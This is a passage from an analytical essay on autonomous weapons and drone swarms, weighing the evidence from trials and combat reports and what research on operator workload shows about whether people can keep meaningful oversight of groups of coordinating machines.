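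*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the developer Scaleout, describes an "arctic strike demonstration" at Karlskoga, where BAE held its event. Karlskoga is some 800 km south of the Arctic Circle, so parts of the account may be marketing. It lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles as targets but doesn't mention an engineering vehicle, a drawn area or the release of a weapon, so it may describe a different flight with the same software.

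The accounts describe a fairly clear division of labour between people and software. People defined the mission, drew the area, set its parameters and pressed start. The software then found and classified objects, worked out their positions, chose one and steered towards it. According to the press accounts, it also dropped the explosive without anyone approving the target.

The drone chose its target using a formula. According to Scaleout, the software gives every detected object a weighted score, using criteria that people can adjust for each mission, and the object with the highest score becomes the target. If something with a higher score comes into view, the drone can switch to it. If the target disappears behind cover, the drone flies to its last known position and looks again. Whoever set the weights could know in advance that, say, a missile launcher would outrank a truck, but not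 which vehicle would score highest that day. Whenever the software detects anything, some object will have the highest score, so much depends on the minimum confidence that the drone requires before it pursues an object. Scaleout doesn't give that figure.

Scaleout reports that its position estimates came within one or two metres of the true target. This is impressive for a small onboard computer, but it doesn't show whether the system identified the target correctly. A drone can locate an ambulance to the nearest metre and still classify it as a command vehicle. Scaleout gives no rate of mistaken identifications, though it acknowledges that heavy fog made detection harder and that camouflage or unfamiliar targets would degrade its models over time.

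When the link is down, the drone stores its detections, and people on the ground receive them only once contact returns. The delayed report may help an investigator, but it comes too late for an operator who would have called off the strike, and a one-way attack drone's unsent reports would presumably be destroyed with it. The software can also change quickly. According to 24 Канал, Scaleout's method can adapt a model trained in the desert to a city within a day. A commander who had spent months learning the old model's typical errors might have to learn the new model's errors from scratch.

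Unlike the Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, the Swedish drone used a camera to tell one vehicle from another. This is harder, and civilian vehicles are more likely to resemble a target. The trial took place on a test range with a pilot ready to take over, so it provides little evidence of how the drone would perform on a busy road after an hour without contact.

### Libya, 2020

Some people think an autonomous weapon attacked human beings in Libya in 2020, six years before the Swedish trial became news. The claim comes from a March 2021 report by the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the country's arms embargo. The panel wrote that as forces of the internationally recognised government drove back those of Khalifa Haftar, drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish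 quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and can fly for about half an hour. According to the panel, these weapons could attack without a data connection to their operators.

News reports soon presented this as perhaps the first time a machine had decided by itself to kill someone, but the panel's evidence doesn't establish that. The report is good evidence that Kargu-2s had reached Libya, and it shows that the panel believed they could attack on their own. But it doesn't identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 was operating autonomously, or anyone who died in one. The sentence about hunting down troops also covers remotely piloted drones and other munitions, so it doesn't show which weapon did what.

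The manufacturer, STM, denied the claim. Its chief executive told *Nikkei Asia* in 2021 that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. STM had an obvious interest in denying it, and had itself advertised an autonomous mode. The drone may have attacked autonomously in Libya, but this has not been proven.

A munition like this destroys itself, which is part of the difficulty. Wreckage may show which model it was but not who or what chose the target. If the link was down and the operator kept no record, the commander might not have been able to find out either.

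Ukrainian investigators say they can prove that Russia lets artificial intelligence choose a drone's final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report. They examined several wrecks, including that of a small winged drone that crashed into a wall on 6 July 2026 while heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The debris killed three civilians. Ukraine is a party to the war, but physical wrecks are better evidence than the Libya panel's brief description. Even if the investigators are right about the software, the crash could have been a flying error, so the three deaths do not by themselves show that the drone chose its target badly.

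### When continuous contact is unnecessary

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that nobody needs constant contact with a platform if the commander has chosen the area and the type of target well. Boulanin and colleagues give this some support. They list using a weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it operates, among the measures that can compensate for its unpredictability.

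Hunting submarines in deep water is a good example in support of the reply. Nobody lives there, and hardly any civilian vessels sound like military submarines. Information about the open sea also goes out of date slowly. A cargo ship travelling at 30 km/h needs more than three hours to cross an area 100 km wide, so a picture that is half an hour old will still be mostly right. The remaining danger is to friendly or neutral submarines, and a navy can at least keep its own out of the area.

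This reply does not hold in a town. At 3,000 people per square kilometre, a fairly ordinary density, the 5-by-5-km box from the earlier example would hold 75,000 people. One of them could step out of a doorway beside a target within seconds, so even a report every minute would be too old. Military vehicles are also hard to pick out among vans and buses. Identifying the right people is harder still, because whether someone is a lawful target depends on what they are doing and can change at any moment, for example if a soldier surrenders. For this reason the ICRC, which Article 36 quotes, finds it "difficult to envisage" how an autonomous weapon aimed at people could be used lawfully.

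Most places are somewhere between empty and crowded. The Persian Gulf is full of tankers, ferries and fishing boats, with airliners overhead, while a stretch of desert or an evacuated front line may be emptier than a shipping lane. What people can know depends on how many civilian objects could match the weapon's target profile, and on whether those objects could arrive unnoticed before the weapon's next contact with its operators or the end of its mission. It also depends on the platform staying where it should.

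It also assumes that the commander's reasons for attacking will last as long as the mission. On 4 May 1945 Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered German submarines to cease hostilities. The next day U-853 torpedoed the *Black Point*, a coal ship, off Rhode Island, killing twelve men. The submarine may not have received the order. It had a full crew, and the *Black Point* was the kind of ship they had gone there to sink.

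## Who decides what when machines coordinate among themselves?

Coordination software decides which machine in a group does what. Because a drone's task can depend on what happens to the others in its group, an operator can know exactly what that task is and still be wrong about where the drone will be in five minutes. Verbruggen describes four ways of organising this coordination. Centralised and hierarchical groups have a planner, while groups that coordinate by consensus or through emergent behaviour do not. A planner is useful to an operator mainly as a place to look up the current plan.

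### Four ways to divide a search

When six drones search a valley for rocket launchers under centralised control, one computer, on the ground or aboard one of the drones, collects reports from all six, decides which drone searches where, and sends out the orders. The drones don't coordinate directly with one another. This is the easiest arrangement to oversee, because the whole plan is in one computer and the operator's screen can display it. Verbruggen adds that centralised groups find good-enough solutions quickly and that people can more easily plan the groups' behaviour in advance. But the calculations are demanding and the orders go out slowly.

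If the group loses an ordinary drone, the planner assigns that drone's part of the valley to another. But if the group loses the planner, the surviving drones have only their last orders and whatever fallback the designers gave them, and the operator's screen may keep showing a plan that is no longer being updated.

Some Ukrainian forces' group control works roughly this way. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system for cargo drones in which the operator marks an area on a map and the software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The operator can switch between drones with a click and takes manual control only in the last minutes of the mission. The ministry credits the system with doubling one battalion's deliveries within a month. This result is for logistics, where sending a drone to the wrong place does much less harm than it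 would in a bombing mission.

Other groups depend on a lead drone. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report, describes a demonstration on a Maryland farm by the drone-software company Auterion. Looking through the lead drone's camera, the operator selected five patches of pixels on a Cold War tank, lifted a red safety cover and pressed a button. Five quadcopters then flew the last 200 metres autonomously, each tracking its own patch, and hit the tank with chalk charges. If the lead drone had crashed during the selection, the operator would have needed a picture from another drone. Losing it after the button press would presumably have reduced the number of hits only from five to four.

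Under hierarchical coordination, the six drones might form two squads of three. The operator assigns each squad leader half of the valley, and the leaders divide it further. The operator sees only what the leaders pass up, perhaps "northern half, three drones, searching", and each layer may drop some detail to save bandwidth. When a squad loses an ordinary member, its leader can reassign the work within the squad, and the operator may notice only that the search has slowed down. When a squad loses its leader, the operator also stops receiving information about the two drones that still work, until one of them takes over as leader or someone contacts them directly.

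Coordination by consensus has no leader. The drones exchange messages until they agree, for example by voting or by holding an auction. In an auction, each drone broadcasts how much time or battery power it would need for a task, and the lowest bidder takes the task. An operator who receives these messages can learn the outcome, but during the bidding two drones may report different plans, and both may be accurately reporting what their software currently holds. If a drone goes missing, the others bid again for its task.

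The defence publisher Janes describes a commercial product from the company Apium that moves the coordination software from a central station into each vehicle. Apium says the vehicles then cooperate with their neighbours "without requiring a constant uplink". This appeals to militaries because an enemy can no longer stop the group by jamming the operator's link. But the group could also change its plan while the link is jammed, and the operator would not hear about the change.

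Reaching agreement can take a lot of radio traffic. If every drone sends a separate message to every other drone, three drones exchange 6 messages in each round, eight exchange 56, and a hundred exchange 9,900. Designers can reduce this traffic by having each drone communicate only with its neighbours, but news of a change then takes longer to reach the whole group.

With emergent coordination, no drone has an assigned task. Each one reacts to its neighbours according to fixed rules. UNIDIR compares this to a jazz ensemble, whose members coordinate by responding to one another. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds made simulated birds flock with three rules: avoid crowding your neighbours, match their speed and heading, and stay close to them. None of the rules described the shape of the flock. In the valley, a rule such as "move away from ground that a neighbour has just searched"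 would spread the drones out. The operator can watch where they go but has no assignments to look up. If one drone crashes, its neighbours drift into the gap, which looks much like ordinary searching on a map.

Verbruggen finds that decentralised groups have no single point of failure and cope best with broken communications, but are less predictable because each unit acts on local information. This complicates oversight because the groups best able to keep working under jamming are also the hardest for an operator to predict. Real systems can mix the four structures. Many robotics researchers wouldn't call a centralised group a swarm.

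### One loss, three changes

A small example shows how quickly a plan can change. A commander has approved strikes on a bridge (task 1) and a fuel depot (task 2), and three armed drones are available. Possible assignments are compared by flying time in minutes.

| Drone | Task 1: bridge | Task 2: depot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 8 |

The software looks for the plan with the lowest total time. There are six ways to assign the two tasks to two different drones. The best plan sends A to the bridge and B to the depot, for a total of 4 + 6 = 10 minutes, and keeps C in reserve. The next best plans total 12 minutes.

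Then an enemy gun crew shoots A down, which leaves two plans. B could stay on the depot while C flies to the bridge, for a total of 6 + 9 = 15. Or B could switch to the bridge while C takes the depot, for a total of 5 + 8 = 13. The software picks the plan with the lower total, so B turns away from the depot, even though no new target or threat has appeared near it and nobody has sent it an order.

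An operator who looked at the screen just before the loss would have seen A bound for the bridge, B bound for the depot and C waiting. None of this is still true, although only one drone was hit. In the previous section, the operator's information went out of date because traffic moved below the platform. Here the cause is an event elsewhere in the group, possibly several kilometres away.

Which drone hits the depot may matter even if the same two targets get hit. Suppose there is a row of houses behind the depot, and the commander approved the strike because drone B carries a small warhead. The software then reassigns the depot to drone C, which carries a larger one, because that plan is the fastest and nobody set the software to account for blast radius. The new plan undermines the commander's reason for approving the strike, but an operator who did not know about the switch would have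 no reason to object.

Designers could avoid some of this by letting the group reassign only tasks left vacant. B would then stay on the depot and C would go to the bridge. That plan takes 15 minutes instead of 13, but the operator's belief about B stays true. Designers could also forbid C from attacking the depot at all. How quickly an operator's information goes out of date is therefore partly a design choice, although a group that gives up efficiency in this way will sometimes arrive late.

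Consensus groups have a further problem when messages are lost. Suppose C receives word that A has crashed but B doesn't. C switches to the new plan, which assigns the bridge to B, and heads for the depot. B, still following the old plan, also heads for the depot. Two drones attack the depot and none attacks the bridge. Or suppose A has only lost its radio. It continues to the bridge, but B and C treat it as crashed, so B flies to the bridge as well. The commander approved one strike on the bridge and gets two. A central planner could have a similar problem if its order to B never arrived, but it could at least detect that B hadn't acknowledged the order.

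### Why tests of single machines prove little about the group

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions between units and is not programmed into any of them. It can be desirable, as in Reynolds's flock, but undesirable behaviour can also emerge even when the software in every unit works correctly.

Suppose a drone's camera software estimates a 60 per cent chance that a lorry is a rocket launcher, and the designers require at least 75 per cent before an attack. The drone shares its estimate, and two other drones that haven't seen the lorry pass it on. If the software treats each report as an independent observation, the estimate rises to about 69 per cent after one repetition and about 77 after two (starting from even odds, the odds go from 1.5 to 1.5² = 2.25 and then 1.5³ = 3.375). The estimate is now above the threshold for an attack, although only one camera has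 seen the lorry. The "F-14" label had a similar effect on the crew of the *Vincennes*.

Engineers can prevent this kind of double counting by marking each observation with its origin. But testing drones one at a time wouldn't reveal the fault, because a drone flying alone receives no repeated observations.

Testing a whole group is much harder than testing machines one at a time because of the number of combinations. Say each drone can be searching, tracking, attacking or returning. Testing ten drones separately means covering 40 cases, but together they have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states. A test team that tried one joint state a minute, day and night, would need about two years for ten drones and about eight years for eleven.

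That figure overstates the difficulty if the drones are interchangeable and all that matters is how many are in each state, because the million combinations then shrink to 286. Some of those may be impossible, for instance if the software prevents more than two drones from attacking at once. But real drones also differ in position, speed, battery charge and the messages they have received, which makes the difficulty greater than the figure suggests. If the map is divided into just 100 squares and each drone may be in any of them, the number of joint states rises from a million to about 10²⁶. A test flight also covers a sequence of states, and the order of events can matter as much as the states themselves, as it did when C was notified of A's loss before B was.

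### Proofs and playbooks

Formal verification offers a way to check a group's behaviour without flying all these combinations. Engineers build a mathematical model of the group and prove that it has a certain property in every state it can reach. In model checking, a computer does this by working through the reachable states. It can easily check a million states, which would take years to fly. For larger numbers, researchers look for proofs that cover many states, or many group sizes, at once. In 2015, Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio published a method for establishing whether a swarm of simple units has a given emergent property without checking each swarm size separately.

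In 2009 Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How described an auction method for sharing tasks and proved that drones using it will settle on an assignment in which no two claim the same task. Under certain assumptions about how people value the tasks, the assignment is also at least half as good as the best possible one. The proof assumes that messages eventually get through. A jammer can stop them, which brings back the case of the two drones at the depot. A proof about coordination also cannot show that the software has identified the target correctly.

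Designers can also restrict the group so that there is less to prove about its behavior. If every drone reliably stays inside a set boundary, so does the group, however its members coordinate. *Powered by Hivemind*, a case study by Shield AI, the US company that makes the Hivemind autonomy software, reports that the software observed such boundaries while flying a single Hornet, a drone made by the European company Destinus. But a limit such as "no more than two drones may attack the same building" applies to the group as a whole, and no drone can follow it without knowing what the others are doing.

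The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme restricted its weapons further by giving them a playbook, a list of approved group behaviours, each available only under conditions that people set beforehand. Janes reports that the weapons could select only from these plays and could not violate their preset rules of engagement. The group therefore had far fewer choices than one would expect from the number of its joint states, and a commander could in principle read the whole list before take-off.

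According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, an F-16 released two modified Small Diameter Bombs in the first flight test, on 15 December 2020. The bombs established contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their software identified two targets that ranked above the jammer under the rules a mission planner had loaded. But the bombs carried an improper software load, so the new guidance commands never reached their navigation systems, and both bombs hit a fail-safe location instead.

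AFRL emphasised that the networked parts had performed well, which is probably fair, since the group reached the decision its planners wanted. The fault lay between that decision and the steering, so a proof about the playbook would still have been true even though both bombs flew somewhere else. An operator who had seen only the group's chosen targets would have been wrong about where both bombs would land. The fail-safe location worked because somebody had picked it in advance.

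Later tests used more bombs. The second, in February 2021, used four (AFRL, 2021). In the last, in May, two F-16s released a total of six, and AFRL (2021) announced that the test had met its three objectives. Six weapons on a test range are a small sample, and the laboratory had already said it did not intend to adopt the technology for this bomb.

The Air Force Research Laboratory called the weapons semi-autonomous because they obeyed preset rules and used only approved plays. Weapons following a priority list such as "launchers before jammers" might fit that description but not the Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous, which requires an operator to choose the targets or target groups.

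### From test ranges to combat

In December 2019 Verbruggen expected operational military swarms to be "a few decades away". UNIDIR wrote in 2020 that none of the military swarm projects it listed had become operational. But by 2024 Ukrainian forces were using software that coordinates groups of machines in combat, although the groups were much smaller than the word "swarm" tends to suggest.

Here is how people and software divided the work in the best-known cases.

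| Case | Group size | What people did | What software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Horde, first test, 2020 | 2 bombs | Set rules, plays and a fail-safe point; released the bombs | Exchanged data and chose two targets |
| Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | 117 drones | Launched the drones and chose targets, with an operator for each drone | Helped with navigation, timing and separation |
| Swarmer groups in Ukraine, from 2024 | Usually 3, up to 8 | Marked an area and authorised the attack | Found the target, planned the route, chose which drone attacked and when |
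| Shield AI trial in Oklahoma, 2026 | 1 relay drone and several others, number unpublished | Defined targets, sent updates and decided whether to engage | Coordinated timing and formation, replanned routes |

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields, is by far the largest of these but provides the weakest evidence about machines coordinating among themselves. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators took part. With an operator for every drone, people could have done most of the coordinating. No public account shows drones reassigning targets after losses. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated up to 20. Either number would be a military success, but the number of aircraft hit doesn't show how the drones divided the work.

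Swarmer's software, which is already used in combat, is better evidence. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report on the Ukrainian company. In a typical attack, one drone scouts, identifies the target and plots a route. The others then carry out the attack and decide exactly when to drop their bombs. According to The Decoder, the group also settles which drone will strike, and if one drops out, others automatically take over its objectives, as in the worked example.

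The most important detail for oversight, when the operator orders the attack, is also the least clear. Cherevko reports that Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said the operator designates a search area and commands the drones to attack once they have located the target. The operator may wait for the scout to find something, look at it and then give the order, in which case a person judges the particular target shortly before the strike. Or the operator may give the order at the start, to take effect when the scout finds a match. The group would then be an autonomous weapon system in the full sense, and the person would have approved an area and a description. A quotation in DroneXL (2025), "You set the target and the drones do the rest", doesn't settle which reading is correct.

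The evidence that the software is in regular use is fairly good. A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used it more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight at once, and the company had tested 25 and was preparing a test with 100. Forces first used the software to lay mines and later to strike troops, equipment and infrastructure. DroneXL reports that military analysts regard this as the first documented routine use of swarm technology in combat. A planner, a navigator and an operator carried out an attack that would normally take nine people, which raises the question of how much each of the three can keep track of.

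The reports also mention that the drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. Cherevko doesn't say how many drones were involved, but more drones generally send more messages, so the jump from eight drones to a hundred may be harder than it sounds. An overloaded network could also delay reports to the operator just as the drones are changing tasks.

Swarmer has since claimed that its technology has completed more than 100,000 combat missions. These may not all have been swarm attacks, because the company also sells command-and-control software and other products, and its statement doesn't separate missions by one drone from missions by a coordinated group. Reaching the total would take about a thousand units with that officer's record. It would be more useful to know how many missions involved drones swapping tasks and how often they attacked the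 wrong thing, but the published accounts give neither figure.

Other Ukrainian systems let one person run several drones without much coordination among the drones themselves. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes how Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, uses route-planning software to let one pilot run up to five heavy bombers. The targets may be 35 to 60 kilometres away, so most of each flight is transit, and the pilot connects to each bomber for only a few minutes to line up its strike. A human therefore looks at each target in turn, but unless someone else on the team is watching, nobody is looking through the other bombers' cameras in the meantime.

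Loose use of the word "swarm" makes all this harder to assess. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls it one of the most overused words of the war and notes that people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. Shaheds that only follow programmed routes are a salvo, however many there are. In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026) urge NATO to follow Ukraine quickly because Ukraine "already uses drone swarm systems". Ukraine does use them, but the combat record so far covers groups of three to eight drones and provides little evidence of how larger groups would behave.

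### What Shield AI showed in Oklahoma

In a trial in Oklahoma, Shield AI flew its V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically, with several Hornets. MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026) reports that the V-BAT relayed messages between a ground station and the Hornets. People uploaded mission plans before launch and sent updates during the flight, and the Hivemind software adapted the flight paths.

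Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* went further, contrasting drones that can only follow a fixed plan with ones that can redistribute tasks across a team "without human intervention", and presenting the trial as a step into the second category. InternetUA, whose article traces back to Defence Blog, then reported that the software had actually redistributed targets in the air with no human intervention, and asked in its headline why the operator was no longer needed. It also described enemy jamming as though it had happened during the test, whereas Defence Blog had discussed jamming as a problem the relay could help with.

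Shield AI's own account is more modest. The second phase of its case study, in which a V-BAT served as a relay for several Hornets, matches the Oklahoma trial, though the case study doesn't name Oklahoma. Hivemind coordinated timing and formation so that the Hornets could approach "operator-defined targets" from several directions at once, but the operator kept the decision to engage. When a Hornet received a new target location through the V-BAT, it replanned its low-altitude route without anyone editing the waypoints by hand.

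By the company's account, the operator was needed. Shield AI reports that the software found new routes to targets that people had chosen. It doesn't report a Hornet taking over another's target after a loss, and it doesn't give the number of Hornets, failed attempts or lost messages. The company benefits from making the trial look impressive, so its statement that people kept control of the strikes is somewhat more credible than a claim about autonomy would have been. But it also benefits from reassuring buyers, and nobody outside the project appears to have published test data. Shield AI (2026) reports that in a later phase in Spain, the final manoeuvre again came on the operator's command.

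A week of demonstration flights with an unpublished number of aircraft can't support MilitaryLeak's conclusion that collaborative drone operations "are ready to deploy today". Verbruggen complained in 2019 that outdoor swarm demonstrations tended to assume good communications and simplify the environment. The relay partly addresses her complaint by giving messages a second path. But if an enemy shot down the V-BAT while it was the only link, the operator on the ground would lose contact with all the Hornets at once, and they might go on coordinating with one another.

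Newer projects apply the same software to other aircraft. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that Hivemind had flown several Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to accompany piloted fighters, in formation and through long-range air-combat tactics. Formation flying shows that the aircraft can adjust their movements to one another, but not who would pick the targets.

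Shield AI is also putting Hivemind into LUCAS, a US programme for cheap one-way attack drones. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the drones should be able to manoeuvre together "without human intervention", while one human operator controls any decision to strike. According to SOFX (2026), the company planned to demonstrate ten or more drones in the second half of 2026, and the surviving drones are designed to reroute when air defences destroy some of the group. If a group of ten quickly loses three drones, the operator may have to approve a strike while the remaining seven are still changing position.

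## How many machines can one operator follow?

An operator who has to approve a strike by seven moving drones must keep track of all seven at once. Robotics researchers use an estimate called fan-out for the number of machines one person can handle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) gives the formula as neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps performing acceptably without the operator, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up to standard.

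Suppose an operator can leave each drone alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds to deal with it. While the first drone flies unattended, the operator has time for six others, so fan-out is 60 / 10 + 1 = 7. But seven drones would keep the operator busy all the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. Each drone takes up 10 seconds in every 70, so four drones would keep the operator busy 57 per cent of the time and five would do so 71 per cent of the time. Four drones would therefore stay under the 70 per cent threshold, and five would slightly exceed it.

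The basic formula also assumes that a drone gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell correct for this by adding the drone's waiting time to the interaction time. If each drone waits 5 seconds, fan-out falls to 60 / (10 + 5) + 1 = 5. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, since people can solve only one complicated problem at a time, or because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

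Cummings and Mitchell tested how much waiting matters by having 12 people, most of them officer cadets or serving officers, each supervise four simulated drones in an attack on air defences. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for a new plan and one with 13. The amount of help from the software varied, and in the most automated version the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant vetoed this within 30 seconds. Waiting lowered the estimated number of drones a person could handle by 36 per cent in that version and by up to 67 per cent in the others.

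Problems that nobody had noticed caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. Participants forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to turn it round. Problems went unnoticed for a mean of about 264 seconds, although it is unclear whether that is per problem or per session. One version of the software highlighted busy periods in advance and suggested fixes, but its users became so absorbed in tidying up the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak evidence, but problems went unnoticed even with the most automated one.

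### When one machine's trouble is everyone's

Estimates like these assume that the robots perform independent tasks, as Crandall and Cummings (2007) state explicitly. The Ukrainian pilots who each run up to five heavy bombers, one strike at a time, come fairly close to meeting this assumption.

The assumption fails for cooperative platforms. In the earlier example with a bridge and a depot, the loss of drone A also gave B and C new tasks, so the operator had two more drones to check. Suppose that one drone in a group of seven crashes and the other six all change tasks. An operator who needs 10 seconds to check each drone will take a minute to check all six, and the last will have been on its new course for 50 seconds before anyone looks at it. If the first strike is 20 seconds away, the operator has time to check only two of the six. A fan-out of seven might be accurate while this mission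 runs normally but useless right after a crash.

The operator's own orders can have the same effect. Sending B back to the depot might prompt the software to move C, and the operator then has to check C too. But cooperation can also reduce the work, because a group that replaces its own losses needs less help than six separate drones. So the fan-out figure may be too high or too low for such a group, and nobody can tell which from the two times alone.

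A further difficulty for oversight is that neglect time measures how long a machine performs acceptably, which depends on someone's definition of "acceptably". A drone that flies quickly and efficiently to the wrong building may pass every check its designers thought of and so record a long neglect time. Crandall (2009) considers neglect time and interaction time valuable measures but "not rich enough" on their own.

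### Directing the group instead of each machine

Operators can avoid much of this work by giving orders to the whole group. The 2018 survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* reports that workload was highest when operators controlled robots manually, but that with methods designed for groups, workload and the number of instructions stayed roughly constant as swarms grew.

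*HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of this idea. The operator can add or cancel missions, change deadlines and priorities, and move particular robots by hand if necessary, while software forms the teams and divides up the work. In one simulated case, 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 subtasks. An operator who follows the 30 tasks has far less to keep track of than one who follows all 450 subtasks. The system is intended for disaster relief, but military operators would presumably find the same arrangement attractive.

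A summary display saves the operator work by leaving out detail, which may include a single drone's error. If the display shows only the average position of 50 drones and one strays two kilometres, the average moves by just 40 metres. If it shows the percentage of drones on task, the figure drops from 100 to 98. Both displays would be accurate, but the error would barely show. A designer could add a warning for drones that stray, but it would not detect a drone that is in the right place and has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier.

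Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that operators often still need access to individual machines, for example to diagnose a fault. They also tested how well people can keep track of the members of a group. Thirty-four people recruited online watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a map. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to say what colour it had been.

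The groups ranged from 4 to 24 drones. Accuracy changed little when a clip showed two more or two fewer drones than the one before, although viewers tended to find a clip more demanding if the previous one had contained slightly more drones. Changes of eight had a clearer effect on accuracy, which fell after an increase and rose after a decrease, compared with clips in which the number stayed the same. Several participants described sudden increases as stressful or panic-inducing. This suggests that an operator may be least reliable just after a second group of drones joins the first, which a commander might well order in the middle of an attack.

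Hunt and colleagues used the vanishing drone to measure how much people can keep track of, not to represent a real failure, which software could often flag automatically. In some ways their viewers' task was easier than a real operator's, because they knew that exactly one drone would vanish in every clip and they had nothing else to do. An operator on a real mission doesn't know whether anything will go wrong, or what it will look like.

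### Boredom

Many operators have too little to do. The MIT News article *Driving drones can be a drag* describes how operators of the Predator, an armed US drone, worked shifts of up to 12 hours and spent most of that time watching and waiting. Mary Cummings, who led much of the research on this problem, calls the job "babysitting the automation".

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested people in a four-hour simulation. Each of the 30 participants with complete results supervised four unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, and had to approve any weapon launch. The software prompted them for input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and only four targets appeared during the session. Participants could talk, eat, read and use their phones, much as operators do during quiet shifts in real control rooms.

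Participants in the simulation were distracted for almost half the time, and their attention declined as the hours passed. According to MIT News, the simulation needed human input about 5 per cent of the time, but participants kept busy for 11 per cent of it. Those who interacted more with the software tended to give less accurate answers when a simulated command centre asked about the mission.

The top scorer concentrated for most of the session. The runner-up was distracted for almost a third of the time but finished only 1 per cent behind. He turned his attention back to the screen at regular intervals, often enough to help the software when necessary. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently.

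That seems right for the simulated mission, in which a vehicle needed almost an hour to cross the map. Someone who checks the screen every five minutes will catch any problem that lasts longer than that, but will usually miss a drone that picks the wrong target and hits it 30 seconds later. The scores also rewarded finding and destroying targets quickly, so the runner-up's result shows that he was good at helping the mission along but gives little evidence of whether he would have caught a bad attack.

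Researchers disagree about how far such findings apply to real operations, and *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes two positions. Some attribute the loss of vigilance to dull laboratory displays that make people feel they have no control, a problem real workstations can avoid. Others argue that automation makes the loss more likely however good the display is, because the operator monitors the system instead of actively controlling it. If they are right, better displays will help only up to a point.

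### Switching between machines and taking over

Switching between machines also makes the operator's job harder. Hussein and Abbass report that people who constantly switch between tasks respond much more slowly and make more errors, and that multitasking is especially demanding when the tasks look alike or draw on the same mental resources. Watching video from ten identical drones over the same town would be an example. After an interruption, people may need a long time to recover their understanding of the main task. Alerts are interruptions too, so an alarm about drone 4 may make the operator lose track of what drone 7 is doing.

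A sudden takeover is the extreme case, because the operator first has to catch up on what the machine has been doing. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this step separately, because mouse clicks recorded when somebody selected a drone, but not when they understood its situation. Participants took an average of 81.5 seconds from selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution. The most automated version allowed 30 seconds to veto a shot. A veto is simpler than a new plan, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a person who has been reading email for ten minutes could easily spend most of those 30 seconds finding out what the drone is about to shoot at.

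### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The best-known evidence that one person can direct a very large group of robots comes from OFFSET, a programme in which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held swarm exercises in mock towns at army training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!", and Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* says "Absolutely".

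The researchers measured workload during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The ground robots and small drones had to search the town for information, deal with hostile devices and secure a high-value target. One person at a time directed them. This person was called the "swarm commander" but did an operator's job, wearing a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the robots. The operator mostly gave orders to groups, such as to survey a particular building. Software then chose suitable vehicles, and each vehicle planned its own route. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the role to that of an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

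Two people took turns in the role, and the researchers collected data on 12 shifts. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. An algorithm combined these into a workload estimate every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3 per cent, were high enough to count as overload. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

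The 3 per cent figure is a rough estimate. Adams and colleagues expected visual work to be one of the main sources of load, but the headset had no eye tracker, so they used average values from a model of one person supervising a single large drone. The noise meter kept failing, and the microphone data were missing for several shifts. Both operators had helped to build the system and had worked on the project for four years, so a soldier with a few weeks' training might have found the job much harder.

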